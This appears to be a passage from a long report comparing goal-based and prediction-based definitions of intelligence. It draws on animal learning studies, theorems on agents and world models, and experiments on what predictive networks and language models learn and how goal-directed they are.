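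Sutton's view of reward allows goals of this kind. He told Patel that the reward is "arbitrary". It might be winning for a chess player or getting nuts for a squirrel, and for animals in general it is gaining pleasure and avoiding pain. He added that part of the reward should come from understanding one's environment better. An agent could earn that part without changing anything outside itself. Sutton proposed it as only one component, but if the reward is arbitrary, it could presumably be the only one.

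He also said that an agent learns its world model from everything it senses, not just from reward. It acts, sees what happens and builds the model from the results. Reward is a small but crucial part of what it learns about. This fits the evidence from mice that learned visual patterns without getting any water. It can also fit the hypothesis in *Reward is enough*, because an agent may need a world model to get reward even if it doesn't learn that model from reward. Sutton began the interview by saying that the problem of intelligence is to understand your world, which sounds closer to definitions based on prediction than to McCarthy's.

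Sutton still considered goals important in 2026, when he called having a goal a "central part of intelligence" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with him and his business partner. He had told Patel it was the essence of intelligence, but this small change in wording doesn't show that he had changed his mind. He also estimated that the skilled use of language makes up 20 per cent or a quarter of intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that a system without goals isn't intelligent at all, unless he meant that share of the abilities a fully intelligent system needs.

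Sutton was more concerned in that interview about systems that can't learn a model of the world and then plan with it. He said no AI system could do this, although he seemed to expect a counterexample. Javed qualified the claim, saying that no system does it with abstractions it has discovered for itself. Sutton did not return to the idea that greater understanding could be part of the reward.

### How play and latent learning fit in

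McCarthy's definition accounts for latent learning better than it first appears to, because it treats intelligence as an ability. Under that definition, Tolman and Honzik's rats had intelligence before anyone put food in the maze and only lacked a reason to use it.

Play with no known aim, such as a bumblebee rolling a ball, is hard to judge under this definition. It might still be evidence of abilities, such as controlling the ball's movement, that the bee could use to pursue a goal.

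Under Legg and Hutter's formula, learning and play count only if they affect how much reward an agent can expect. Exploring often reduces reward at first. In one of their examples, an agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step. Another spends 80 steps exploring, with an average reward of 0.2, and then earns 1 at every step. After 100 steps, the first agent has 90 and the explorer has 36. They are level after 640 steps, and after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900.

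A maze that never contains food adds nothing to any rat's score, however well the rat learns it. But the formula also includes mazes where food appears on the eleventh day, and a rat that has already learned the layout will do better in those. A general tendency to learn without reward therefore raises a rat's score, provided that the rat eventually gains more reward from it than it loses. Two rats with the same tendency get the same score even if only one of them ever finds food.

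The same reasoning applies to play. A tendency to roll balls could raise a bee's score under the formula if rolling them makes the bee better at handling flowers. Otherwise, it only takes up time the bee could have spent collecting food. The bee's enjoyment would not add to its score unless the environment rewarded it.

Latent learning is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis that reward is enough. Silver and colleagues write that, over long streams of experience, "without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible", where feedback means reward. If this applied to all learning, Tolman and Honzik's rats would be evidence against it, unless something other than food rewarded them. Silver and colleagues may mean only that an agent can't learn which actions serve its goal without some signal of progress, which is much more plausible.

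They could also say that exploring is itself rewarding, or that evolution favoured animals that learn their surroundings. Either explanation may be true, but the squirrel's hunger no longer explains all its behaviour, because a well-fed animal that plays or explores needs some other reward. Adding one general reward for understanding the world, as Sutton suggests, would keep the account fairly simple, but separate rewards for rolling balls, riding carousels and playing hide-and-seek would bring back the specialised goals that Silver and colleagues wanted to replace.

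## Can intelligence be defined by sensing and modelling instead?

If an animal needs a separate reward for understanding its surroundings, it may be simpler to define intelligence as that understanding and leave reward out. The idea is older than AI. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions. It could then try several actions in the model and take the best one.

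Craik used "model" to mean something that works in the same way as the thing it stands for, whether or not it looks similar. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers. It looks nothing like the sea, but it combines several regular movements much as the tide does, so its readings match the height of the water. An animal with such a model could work out in its head that some actions would be mistakes before trying them, as an engineer can work out on paper that a bridge would fall down before building it.

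Craik was explaining how thought works, not defining intelligence. In his account, the organism uses its model to find the best action, which implies that it prefers some outcomes to others. Later researchers have tried to separate the model from the preferences.

### Models learned by moving

Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer who turned to brain research, defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argued that the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, learns its model by combining sensing with movement. For example, someone who reaches into a dark cupboard and touches a cup with one fingertip feels only a smooth curve. As the finger moves, the brain predicts what it will feel next, such as a rim or a handle, and corrects its model if the prediction was wrong.

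Hawkins thinks goals come from outside the neocortex, mainly from older parts of the brain that produce hunger, fear and other drives. He compares the neocortex's knowledge to a map, which can show the way to a town but has no goals. He concludes that intelligent machines need not be dangerous.

Latent learning supports this division, since rats and mice learned mazes and visual patterns without food or water as a reward. The anatomical claim is less secure, because mice born without a neocortex could still learn routes through a labyrinth, and crows, which lack a layered neocortex like a mammal's, can plan several steps ahead. These findings don't affect the definition, because a system could learn a model with another kind of brain, or without one.

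What a creature learns also depends on where it goes and what it touches, and something has to determine both. A hungry rat may learn more about the corners that smell of food. Its model of the world might then reflect its goals even if the model itself contains none.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He argued that the world is its own best model, because a robot can look again instead of consulting an internal copy that may be out of date. His robots combined layers of simple behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, without a central map. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) summarise his position as the claim that intelligence needs only perception and action, and that models merely make it more practical.

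The spider *Portia* fits Brooks's view, since a simple rule about horizontal lines seems to explain its long detours. His view works less well when the relevant part of the world is out of sight, as when a crow looks behind a screen for food. The crow's record of where the food could be may be much simpler than a map, but it is more than a response to what the crow can see.

### Measuring intelligence by prediction

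A definition based on modelling needs some way to compare models, and the obvious way is to compare their predictions. The computer scientist David Gamez, in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, argues for this partly by criticising measures based on goals. If two agents both work out how to move a heavy rock 50 metres, but only one is strong enough to do it, the strong one would score higher for intelligence on a measure based on success. And if a light switches on and off at random, an agent could adopt every possible pattern for the next 1,000 steps as a goal and be certain to achieve one of them without doing anything.

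McCarthy had already dealt with the rock example by limiting intelligence to the computational part of achieving goals. Legg and Hutter avoid the problem of self-chosen goals by letting the environment determine the reward. Gamez's other complaint, that reward can come with little thought, is harder to dismiss. People get a good deal of reward from drinking beer and watching Netflix, and an animal surrounded by food can do very well without thinking much.

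Gamez's *P* (2025) sets out his alternative measure, based on the hypothesis that prediction is the most important component of intelligence. The measure adds up how accurate an agent's predictions are in its normal environment and takes account of how complex the predictions and the perceived environment are. It measures complexity as Legg and Hutter do, by the length of the shortest program. Gamez tried the measure on an agent in a virtual maze and on another that predicted a time series. He hopes to rank humans, animals and machines on a single scale with a true zero, so that it would make sense to call one twice as intelligent as another.

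His two experiments show that researchers can calculate such a score for simple agents, but not that it would rank a crow and a dog correctly. Still, the approach has an advantage for animals, because researchers can measure each species' predictions in its normal environment without choosing a task for it. A mouse that explored a labyrinth could score well even if it never drank the water reward. By contrast, anyone who designs one set of tests for people and pigeons has to decide how much navigation to include, and pigeons will do better the more there is.

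Chen adds that goal-based definitions rarely explain how a system achieves its goals, and that prediction can explain much of this. He describes someone who expects a 30-minute walk to school, finds after 20 minutes that he is only halfway, and starts to run. The new prediction explains how he knows he'll be late but, as Chen points out, not why he runs. If intelligence were defined by prediction, two people who both predict rain would also count as equally intelligent even if only one takes an umbrella, and so would a weather-forecasting system count as intelligent.

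### The leaves and the predator

A creature can be very good at predicting the wrong things, even before it acts. Suppose two creatures live in the same wood. Every second, a patch of leaves turns either its light or its dark side, and a predator moves either left or right. For a creature that hasn't found the pattern, both possibilities are equally likely each time, so the leaves and the predator each provide 1 bit of information a second.

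The first creature predicts the leaves perfectly but can only guess what the predator will do, so it loses 0 bits a second on the leaves and 1 bit a second on the predator. The second creature predicts the predator perfectly but can only guess about the leaves, so it also loses 1 bit a second. After a minute, each has lost 60 bits. Most people would call the second creature cleverer, but a measure that adds up prediction errors gives both the same score. Adjusting for complexity leaves the scores equal if the leaves and the predator follow equally complex patterns.

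We can separate them by giving the streams different weights.

| Weights | Loss of the leaf-watcher | Loss of the predator-watcher |
|---|---|---|
| Both streams count fully | 1 bit a second | 1 bit a second |
| Predator 0.9, leaves 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Predator 0.1, leaves 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Nothing in the two streams determines which weights to use. We give the predator more weight because it might eat the creature, and that reason depends on what the creature needs rather than on how well the creature predicts.

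This makes the definition depend on goals again, though the creature may not represent them. If the weights depend on what helped its ancestors survive, they come from evolutionary function, and the creature needn't want anything. A machine has no evolutionary function, so someone would have to choose its weights, much as a tester assigns a goal.

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, builds the weights into a definition. He counts only the information in a system's internal state that helps to predict or control what matters to it, beyond what its recent observations provide. He writes this as *I*(*M*; *Z* | *H*), where *M* is the internal state, *Z* is the part of the future that matters and *H* is what the system has recently sensed and done. If *Z* is the predator's next move, the predator-watcher has 1 useful bit and the leaf-watcher has none.

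In Djordjevic's example, an agent observes two bits. One determines which of two actions keeps it safe, and the other is irrelevant. An agent that learns the rule stores 1 useful bit. An agent that memorises every combination stores 2 bits, of which 1 is useful. A third agent stores only the irrelevant bit. The first two make no mistakes in training, while the third is right half the time. In simulated environments with varying amounts of irrelevant information, the rule-learner always met the standard for success, the memoriser met it in 54 per cent of them, and the third agent never did.

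The example shows why storing more isn't the same as understanding more. But Djordjevic had to say which bit mattered, and he accepts that physics alone can't determine this. The energy used by memory can't determine it either. He cites work showing that a physical system wastes energy by storing information that predicts nothing, but the leaf-watcher's memory predicts the leaves perfectly, so it wouldn't waste energy in this way.

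Relevance alone isn't enough. A tick waits on a plant, lets go when it detects a chemical that mammals give off, and often lands on a mammal. Almost everything it attends to matters to it, yet few people would call it clever. A satisfactory measure would have to account for both how much a creature can predict and how useful those predictions are, with some rule for weighing one against the other.

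### Is the leaf-watcher less intelligent?

Someone who defines intelligence by prediction could accept the tie and say that perhaps the leaf-watcher is just as clever as the other creature, only worse adapted to the wood. Similarly, a scholar who deciphers a dead language isn't less intelligent than a tax lawyer, even if the lawyer's knowledge is more useful. This reply is reasonable, and it keeps intelligence separate from success. But it means giving up the ordinary idea that noticing what matters is part of being intelligent, which seems a considerable loss when an animal's survival can depend on noticing a predator.

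Another reply is to test the creatures in many environments and average their scores. A creature that can predict only leaves will do badly in most environments, and so will one that can predict only predators. A third creature that could learn whatever pattern it met would score higher on average than either, so the average measures general ability rather than skill at predicting one stream.

The average still needs weights. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, and we can apply the same idea to the two streams. Suppose the pattern of the leaves takes 3 bits to describe and the predator's takes 5. Their weights are then 1/8 and 1/32. The leaf-watcher loses 1/32 a second, while the predator-watcher loses 1/8, four times as much. Leaves may well be simpler than predators, so this weighting would favour the wrong creature. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013)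 raises a similar worry, that Legg and Hutter's average gives a very high weight to the simplest problems.

Their original measure avoids the tie because each environment's reward determines what matters there, which a measure that averages only predictions lacks. McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the original measure needs a reward specified from outside, and looks for one that researchers could derive from the environment itself.

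### Benefiting from predictions

Chen's solution is to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately "and to benefit from that prediction". He calls the second part gainability, which consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. In a fable he discusses, a crow can't reach the water in a pitcher, so it drops in pebbles until the water rises. The crow has to think of using the pebbles, predict that they will raise the water, and value getting a drink.

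This handles the umbrella and the predator well. The person who stays dry benefits from the forecast, and the creature that dodges the predator benefits from watching it. Chen also gives the example of two people who predict a good olive harvest equally well, but one makes better use of her prediction. She hires olive presses cheaply in advance and makes a fortune renting them out, while the other person uses less oil until the price falls.

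The new definition includes goals, because nothing can benefit a creature unless some results are better for it than others. Chen allows these values to concern something other than the creature's own welfare, such as its family. He admits that judging a benefit can be subjective. An animal that licks a wound looks intelligent to someone who thinks licking helps the wound heal, but unintelligent to someone who thinks licking causes infection. He replies that the everyday idea of intelligence is partly subjective too. That may be true, but subjectivity makes his definition less exact, and exactness is one of the criteria he takes from Carnap.

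He also doesn't say how to combine the two parts. He writes that a creature that thinks of many possible actions may be highly intelligent even if it predicts poorly. This is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires accurate predictions and benefits that come from them. If having many ideas can offset poor prediction, we need to know how many ideas make up for how much error.

### Learning efficiently and following examples

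In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet offered a compromise between defining intelligence by goals and defining it by modelling. He argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. If two learners start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, one after ten examples and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent by this measure. Chollet considered skill at a task poor evidence of intelligence because a designer can produce it by building in the right knowledge or providing enormous amounts of practice.

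To apply this test in the wood, a researcher could introduce a third stream, such as rustling in the grass, and see how quickly each creature learned its pattern. Neither creature would get credit simply for what it could already predict. The leaf-watcher might learn faster, and that would be a good reason to call it intelligent, even though it had been using that ability on leaves.

Chollet's definition is a middle case because it gives credit for learning but still needs tasks, and someone has to decide what counts as doing them well. Those standards are assigned goals, though the skill could be forecasting, which need not change anything in the world. Chen objects that the definition relies too heavily on assumptions about a learner's prior knowledge and computing resources, and notes that learning efficiency varies over the course of learning. A beginner at chess may improve more in a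 week than a master does in a year, so a fair comparison would have to account for the stage each had reached. Prior knowledge is especially hard to account for in animals. A mouse has inherited a lot that helps it in tunnels, and nobody knows how to measure it.

Another proposal, Algorithmic Common Intelligence (ACI), replaces goals with examples of right action. It defines intelligence as doing the same thing in new situations as in those examples, much as a common-law judge follows precedent. Let *A* be a record of right actions and *B* a possible continuation. The probability that *B* is right equals the probability that an ideal predictor assigns to *B* coming next after *A*. This predictor uses every hypothesis a computer could express and gives more weight to simpler ones. An agent may contain parts that pursue goals, but no final goal governs the whole agent.

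For an animal, the examples include the history of its ancestors. This gives ACI an answer to the dark room problem. A creature leaves the room because its past and its ancestors' past contain many cases of leaving such places and none of staying until death. Similarly, it watches the predator because ancestors that watched only the leaves were less likely to have descendants.

But those examples come from ancestors that survived, so evolutionary function still determines what counts as right. Survival is also a crude standard, because an ancestor that survived may have done many pointless or risky things, and the record doesn't show which of its actions deserve copying. With a machine, people would have to choose the examples, probably with some purpose in mind. ACI would let them do this without stating the purpose exactly, which is an advantage when a purpose is hard to put into words.

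### Does prediction alone meet the usual definitions?

Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence requires grounding but not a body. By grounding, they mean that a system's symbols get their meaning from things outside the symbols. They list four properties that together are enough for intelligence: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They think prediction is the only one a system can have without grounding.

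This doesn't yet show that grounding is necessary, since a set of properties can be sufficient for intelligence without each one being necessary. To complete the argument, Ma and Narayanan claim that prediction alone satisfies none of five established definitions of intelligence. If so, each definition requires at least one of the other properties, and therefore grounding. The argument depends on this claim, but they state it in a single sentence and don't check it against each definition.

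Two of the five definitions are Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's. The other three come from psychologists: Linda Gottfredson (1997), Ulric Neisser and colleagues (1996), and David Wechsler (1958), who designed widely used intelligence tests. We can test the claim by imagining a system that makes excellent predictions but has no preferences and never chooses an action.

| Definition | Would the predictor satisfy it? |
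|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in many environments | No, because it doesn't act |
| Chollet: efficiently turning experience and prior knowledge into new skills | Possibly, if it quickly learns to forecast new kinds of events |
| Gottfredson: reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience | Only in part, because it has nothing to plan for |
| Neisser and colleagues: understanding complex ideas, adapting, reasoning and overcoming obstacles | Only in part, because nothing is an obstacle to a system with no aim |
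| Wechsler: acting purposefully, thinking rationally and dealing effectively with the environment | No, because it has no purpose |

The claim holds for every definition except Chollet's, clearly for Legg and Hutter's and Wechsler's and fairly well for the other two. Ma and Narayanan say that learning from experience requires some idea of which states are good. However, a weather forecaster can learn from its errors without caring what the weather is. Sutton's argument had the same problem. Ma and Narayanan could reply that a forecaster that learns does more than predict. That would defend their statement, but it would also show that a system can have a second property on their list, learning, without motivation.

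Their result is also less damaging to Gamez than it sounds. Most of the five definitions mention goals, purposes or obstacles, so a system without any aim was bound to fail them. Gamez wouldn't expect his new definition to agree with Wechsler's. The comparison is better evidence about ordinary use, Carnap's first criterion, because it suggests that psychologists have usually used "intelligence" to include some kind of purposeful action.

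Ma and Narayanan accept that an "uncaring computer algorithm" that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively. Their idea of motivation therefore requires only an assigned goal, which is also enough for McCarthy.

### Why capable agents need a world model

The two approaches may be closer than these disputes suggest. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its world works.

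In this setting, the world is in one of a finite number of states. Each action leads to a next state with some fixed probability, and the world model is the full set of those probabilities. A goal is to reach certain states, perhaps several in order, and it may include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot could either carry out all the steps of a repair or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of steps in it. The agent also has bounded regret, which means its chance of achieving each goal can't fall too far below that of the best possible agent.

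The theorem concerns an agent that can pursue goals of up to *n* steps, where *n* is at least 2. If someone knows how the agent acts when given each goal, they can work out a model of the world with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

- P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state.
- P̂ is the estimate of P recovered from the agent's behaviour.
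- n is the maximum depth of the goals.
- δ is the maximum failure rate. If δ is 0.1, the agent achieves every goal at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent would.

Recovery works by offering the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. We could ask the agent to make the door open either at most 50 times in 100 pulls or more than 50 times, and its first move would show which goal it had chosen. We then repeat the choice with other numbers in place of 50. If the agent switches goals at around 70, the door probably opens about 70 per cent of the time. To choose well, the agent must be sensitive to this probability, though it never has to state it.

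When P is 0.5, the maximum errors are as follows.

| Maximum depth of goals | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 steps | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 51 steps | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 201 steps | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 1,001 steps | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An error limit of 0.71 guarantees nothing, since an estimate of 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5 in either direction. But an agent that can pursue goals of 1,001 steps must have a fairly accurate model, even if it does only a tenth as well as the best possible agent. An agent may still know little about rare events. If P is 0.01, n is 51 and δ is 0.1, the error can be 0.021, about twice the probability, so the agent could behave as though the event never happened.

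In a maze where each turn always leads to the same place, every probability is 0 or 1, so the formula allows no error. But the theorem requires an agent that can pursue many different goals on request, and the mice in the labyrinth showed only that they could reach the water port and the way out, so it doesn't imply that they had a perfect model.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the complete state of the world, but a mouse between opaque walls can't. Every state must be reachable from every other, there must be at least two actions, and the probabilities mustn't change. The agent must always respond the same way to the same history and goal. No real animal meets all these conditions. However, the proof uses only a small set of *n* goals, not every goal the agent could have.

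Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The models recovered from them still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests the result doesn't depend on near-perfect agents, at least in a very small world.

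Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals depend only on the outcome of its next action, we can learn nothing useful from even perfect performance about the size of any probability. Suppose one lever is more likely than another to produce food at once. The agent should pull that lever whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1, so it needs to know which lever is better but not how likely either is to work. A frog that snaps at passing insects may be this kind of agent.

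An older result, the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), is often cited as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller always responds to the same state in the same way. A controller that did the same thing in every state could meet this condition, though studying it would reveal little about the world.

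The newer theorem is a serious problem for Brooks if he meant that an agent could achieve a wide range of long-term goals without learning how the world works. It is less of a problem for his claim that engineers needn't build in an explicit model, because the agent's knowledge may be spread through its responses to different goals. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. An observer might be able to extract predictions that the agent itself cannot make.

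### Models without goals

Richens and colleagues start with what an agent does for each goal and recover the world model. The theorem doesn't show that anything with a good world model can achieve goals. Planning needs a goal as well as a model to work out what to do, and inverse reinforcement learning needs an agent's behaviour as well as a model to infer its goal. A model by itself determines neither a goal nor a way of acting. For example, two rats could know the same maze equally well, but one might walk to the food while the other went to sleep.

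Even with a goal, a good model may not be enough. AlphaZero had the rules of Go from the start, so it could work out exactly which position would follow any move, but it still had to learn which moves lead to a win. Richens and colleagues also note that an agent with a good world model could still fail through errors in planning. In principle, someone with unlimited time could use an accurate model to find a good way of achieving any clearly stated goal, but an animal facing a predator has to act quickly.

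A definition based on modelling therefore includes systems that McCarthy's would exclude, and it needs its own limit. Kelvin's tide predictor models the sea very well, but few people would call it intelligent. Hawkins can exclude it without mentioning goals, because the machine didn't learn its model; a person built it in. He can exclude the library that worried Legg and Hutter for the same reason. He can't exclude a forecasting program that learns from past weather this way, so anyone who accepts this definition should either call such a program intelligent to some degree or explain what it lacks besides a goal.

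For most of the animals discussed so far, the choice between definitions makes little difference. Tolman and Honzik's rats, for example, count as intelligent under either one. The choice matters for a system that learns a detailed model of the world but has no way of choosing among actions. Such systems are rare among animals but fairly easy to build.

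## What do machines built to predict or to explore show?

A base model, which has learned only to predict text, is probably the closest thing we have to such a system, but few people use one directly. Developers make the assistants and agents that companies offer by training base models further. People rate a model's answers, and the training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Developers also give the model mathematics or programming problems and reward it for solving them.

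An AI assistant that repairs a program has been trained with rewards and given a goal by its user, so its success isn't evidence that a system can be intelligent without goals. When it fails, the cause may be the reward training that came after it learned to predict, so the failure doesn't show that prediction isn't enough for intelligence. Evidence on whether prediction is enough has to come from systems that have only learned to predict.

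Even a base model involves goals in some sense. Its designers gave it the task of predicting text, and much of that text comes from people who have goals. Suppose it reads the first twenty moves of a chess game between two grandmasters and predicts the next one. An accurate prediction will usually be a strong move, so "it wants to win" would describe the output fairly well. If the same model reads a game between two beginners, an accurate prediction may be a blunder, whereas a chess program trying to win would play well in both games. The goal of winning belongs to the players, and the model only has to predict their moves.

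### Do predictors learn how the world works?

The best-known evidence that models trained to predict can form representations of the world comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing tiles on a 64-square board. Researchers trained a language model on lists of moves without showing it a board. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes how they found a representation of the board inside the model and could control the model's output by changing that representation. Other researchers have reported similar results for chess, and have found representations of space and time in large language models.

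These findings show that the model has information about the board and uses it to predict moves, but it might not be able to use that information for anything else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, based on the history of astronomy. Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance, and his law also solved problems that the ellipses couldn't.

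Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in those positions (an R² above 0.9999). They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, using 1 per cent of the true forces as examples. A network that already used forces to predict orbits should have learned this easily, but this one predicted the forces poorly even for our own solar system.

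To find out what law the network was following, the researchers trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its answers. In Newton's law, the force between masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at distance *r* is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), didn't include distance. The same method recovered Newton's law when the researchers gave a system the true masses, positions and velocities, so the method didn't cause the failure.

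They also tested Othello again, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. They labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, trained a network on a few labelled games, and checked whether it gave the same label to other games that reached the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 if it had first learned to predict Othello moves and 0.71 if it hadn't. On a much simpler task, tracking a position on a line with five places, learning to predict moves first raised the score from 0.27 to 0.48.

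When the researchers had networks reconstruct the Othello board, the reconstructions often had tiles in the wrong places but allowed the same moves as the true board. This may be because predicting the next legal move requires only enough information about the board to determine which moves are legal, so the training does little to make a network distinguish boards that allow the same moves.

The orbit result raises a difficulty for measuring intelligence mainly by prediction, as Gamez does. The network's predictions were almost perfect within its narrow domain, yet it couldn't infer how strongly the sun pulls on a planet.

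### A more favourable result

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got further in *From Kepler to Newton* by changing how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so their network had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it had little chance of working out a force that depends on distance. They gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small random errors during training so that the networks would learn to recover from their own mistakes.

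This was still not enough to produce an accurate representation of force. When a network could use 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but encoded the force less well, at about 0.9. A network limited to the last two positions encoded the force better, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

A little mathematics shows why. Over a short time Δ*t*,

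*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*)Δ*t*²,

where *r* is now the planet's position and *a* is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms on the right continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network that sees only two positions needs the acceleration to predict the bend. With a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue along it.

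The result shows that learning to predict can produce a representation of force, but the problem was easier than the original one. The sun's mass never changed, so the planet's position alone determined its acceleration. The researchers showed two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more. They also found the force by looking for it in the network's activity, which is a less demanding test than having the network use the force in a new task. The networks that fitted ellipses made more accurate predictions, so selecting networks only for accuracy would have favored Kepler's solution over Newton's.

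The ellipse-fitting network can predict where a planet will go if nothing interferes, which is enough to count as a world model under a looser definition. But a world model, as this report uses the term, should also predict the results of actions, such as pushing the planet off course, and a fitted ellipse doesn't predict those.

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, trained networks to predict the results of actions. They built artificial worlds with 1,024 places and rules such as "right always undoes left". A network was trained on 95 per cent of the possible moves and had to predict the results of the rest, all of which followed from the rule and the training moves. For example, if going left from place 2 leads to place 1, going right from place 1 must lead to place 2.

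Networks that predicted one step at a time learned the moves they saw but did no better than chance on moves they hadn't seen. The researchers then hid the places in between, so the networks had to work out where two moves in a row would lead. Accuracy on the unseen moves rose to an average of 96 per cent for three kinds of rule, including this one. The networks still couldn't learn rules such as "making this move four times brings you back to where you started".

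The same change helped language models that learned facts about families. After reading sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", they correctly answered about 1 per cent of questions about unseen relations. After reading "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", they correctly answered 73 per cent of the questions about grandparents. Part of the improvement came from the second wording nearly stating the answer. In the artificial worlds, removing this kind of shortcut reduced accuracy from 92 to 50 per cent, which is still far above chance.

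All of these networks learned something about their worlds without any reward for reaching a goal, much as rats and mice do. How much they learned depended heavily on what they had to predict. Most were tiny compared with the language models people use. A large base model trained on physics textbooks might do better, but accurate predictions wouldn't be enough to show that it did.

### Can researchers measure a language model's goals?

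Tests for goals have mostly used assistants, not base models. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully a model uses its abilities when someone gives it a goal. A model may fail because it can't do the task, so they compared its result with the best result its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result for its abilities − random result).

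Suppose the goal is to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, and choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. If a model could average 17 cm by measuring as carefully as it can, but actually averages 16.5 cm, it gains 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over random choice and scores 1.5/2 = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall, on average, as its measuring ability allows.

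In the experiment, a model could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contained a random error. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately eight models could measure a single block when that was the whole task. When measuring was only the first step in building a tower, every model took fewer measurements per block. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then went ahead after one. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

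These were models from early 2025 or before, so their scores are little guide to current ones. The difficulty of interpreting such scores will last longer, and animal researchers face it too. A thirsty mouse that leaves the water port may want to explore, and a model that stops measuring may be pursuing another goal, such as keeping its answers short, which its developers may have trained it to do. High scores can also mislead. The researchers treated the number of measurements as a sign of persistence, but some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same output, which looks more like habit than determination.

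Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. They gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. They could reconstruct a rough map from its internal activity, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and its moves broadly fitted this map. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key first in every run.

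They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. This is a little like a rat that keeps pressing a lever when it can get the food without pressing. But the instructions had explained what the key was, and people rarely mention a key that doesn't open anything, so the model may have taken it to be part of the task.

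The reconstructed map is fairly good evidence that the model represents where the goal is. But a represented goal must also be something the system values, and the model could keep track of the goal square just because its instructions mention it. An adapted outcome devaluation test could tell the model halfway through that the square no longer matters, without telling it to stop, and see whether it still goes there. If it stopped, it might only be obeying a new instruction, though it isn't clear what else losing interest in a goal would involve for a system whose goals all come from instructions.

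### Is a goal in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no test can measure goals objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, or any cheese, or just to stop another mouse from getting it, and watching the mouse won't show which description is right. Looking inside the mouse may not help either, because it might find cheese by searching for something yellow, and then part of what makes cheese its goal lies outside its head.

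They also point out that two systems can pursue the same goal by very different internal means. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. They then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's stored numbers which task it had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance.

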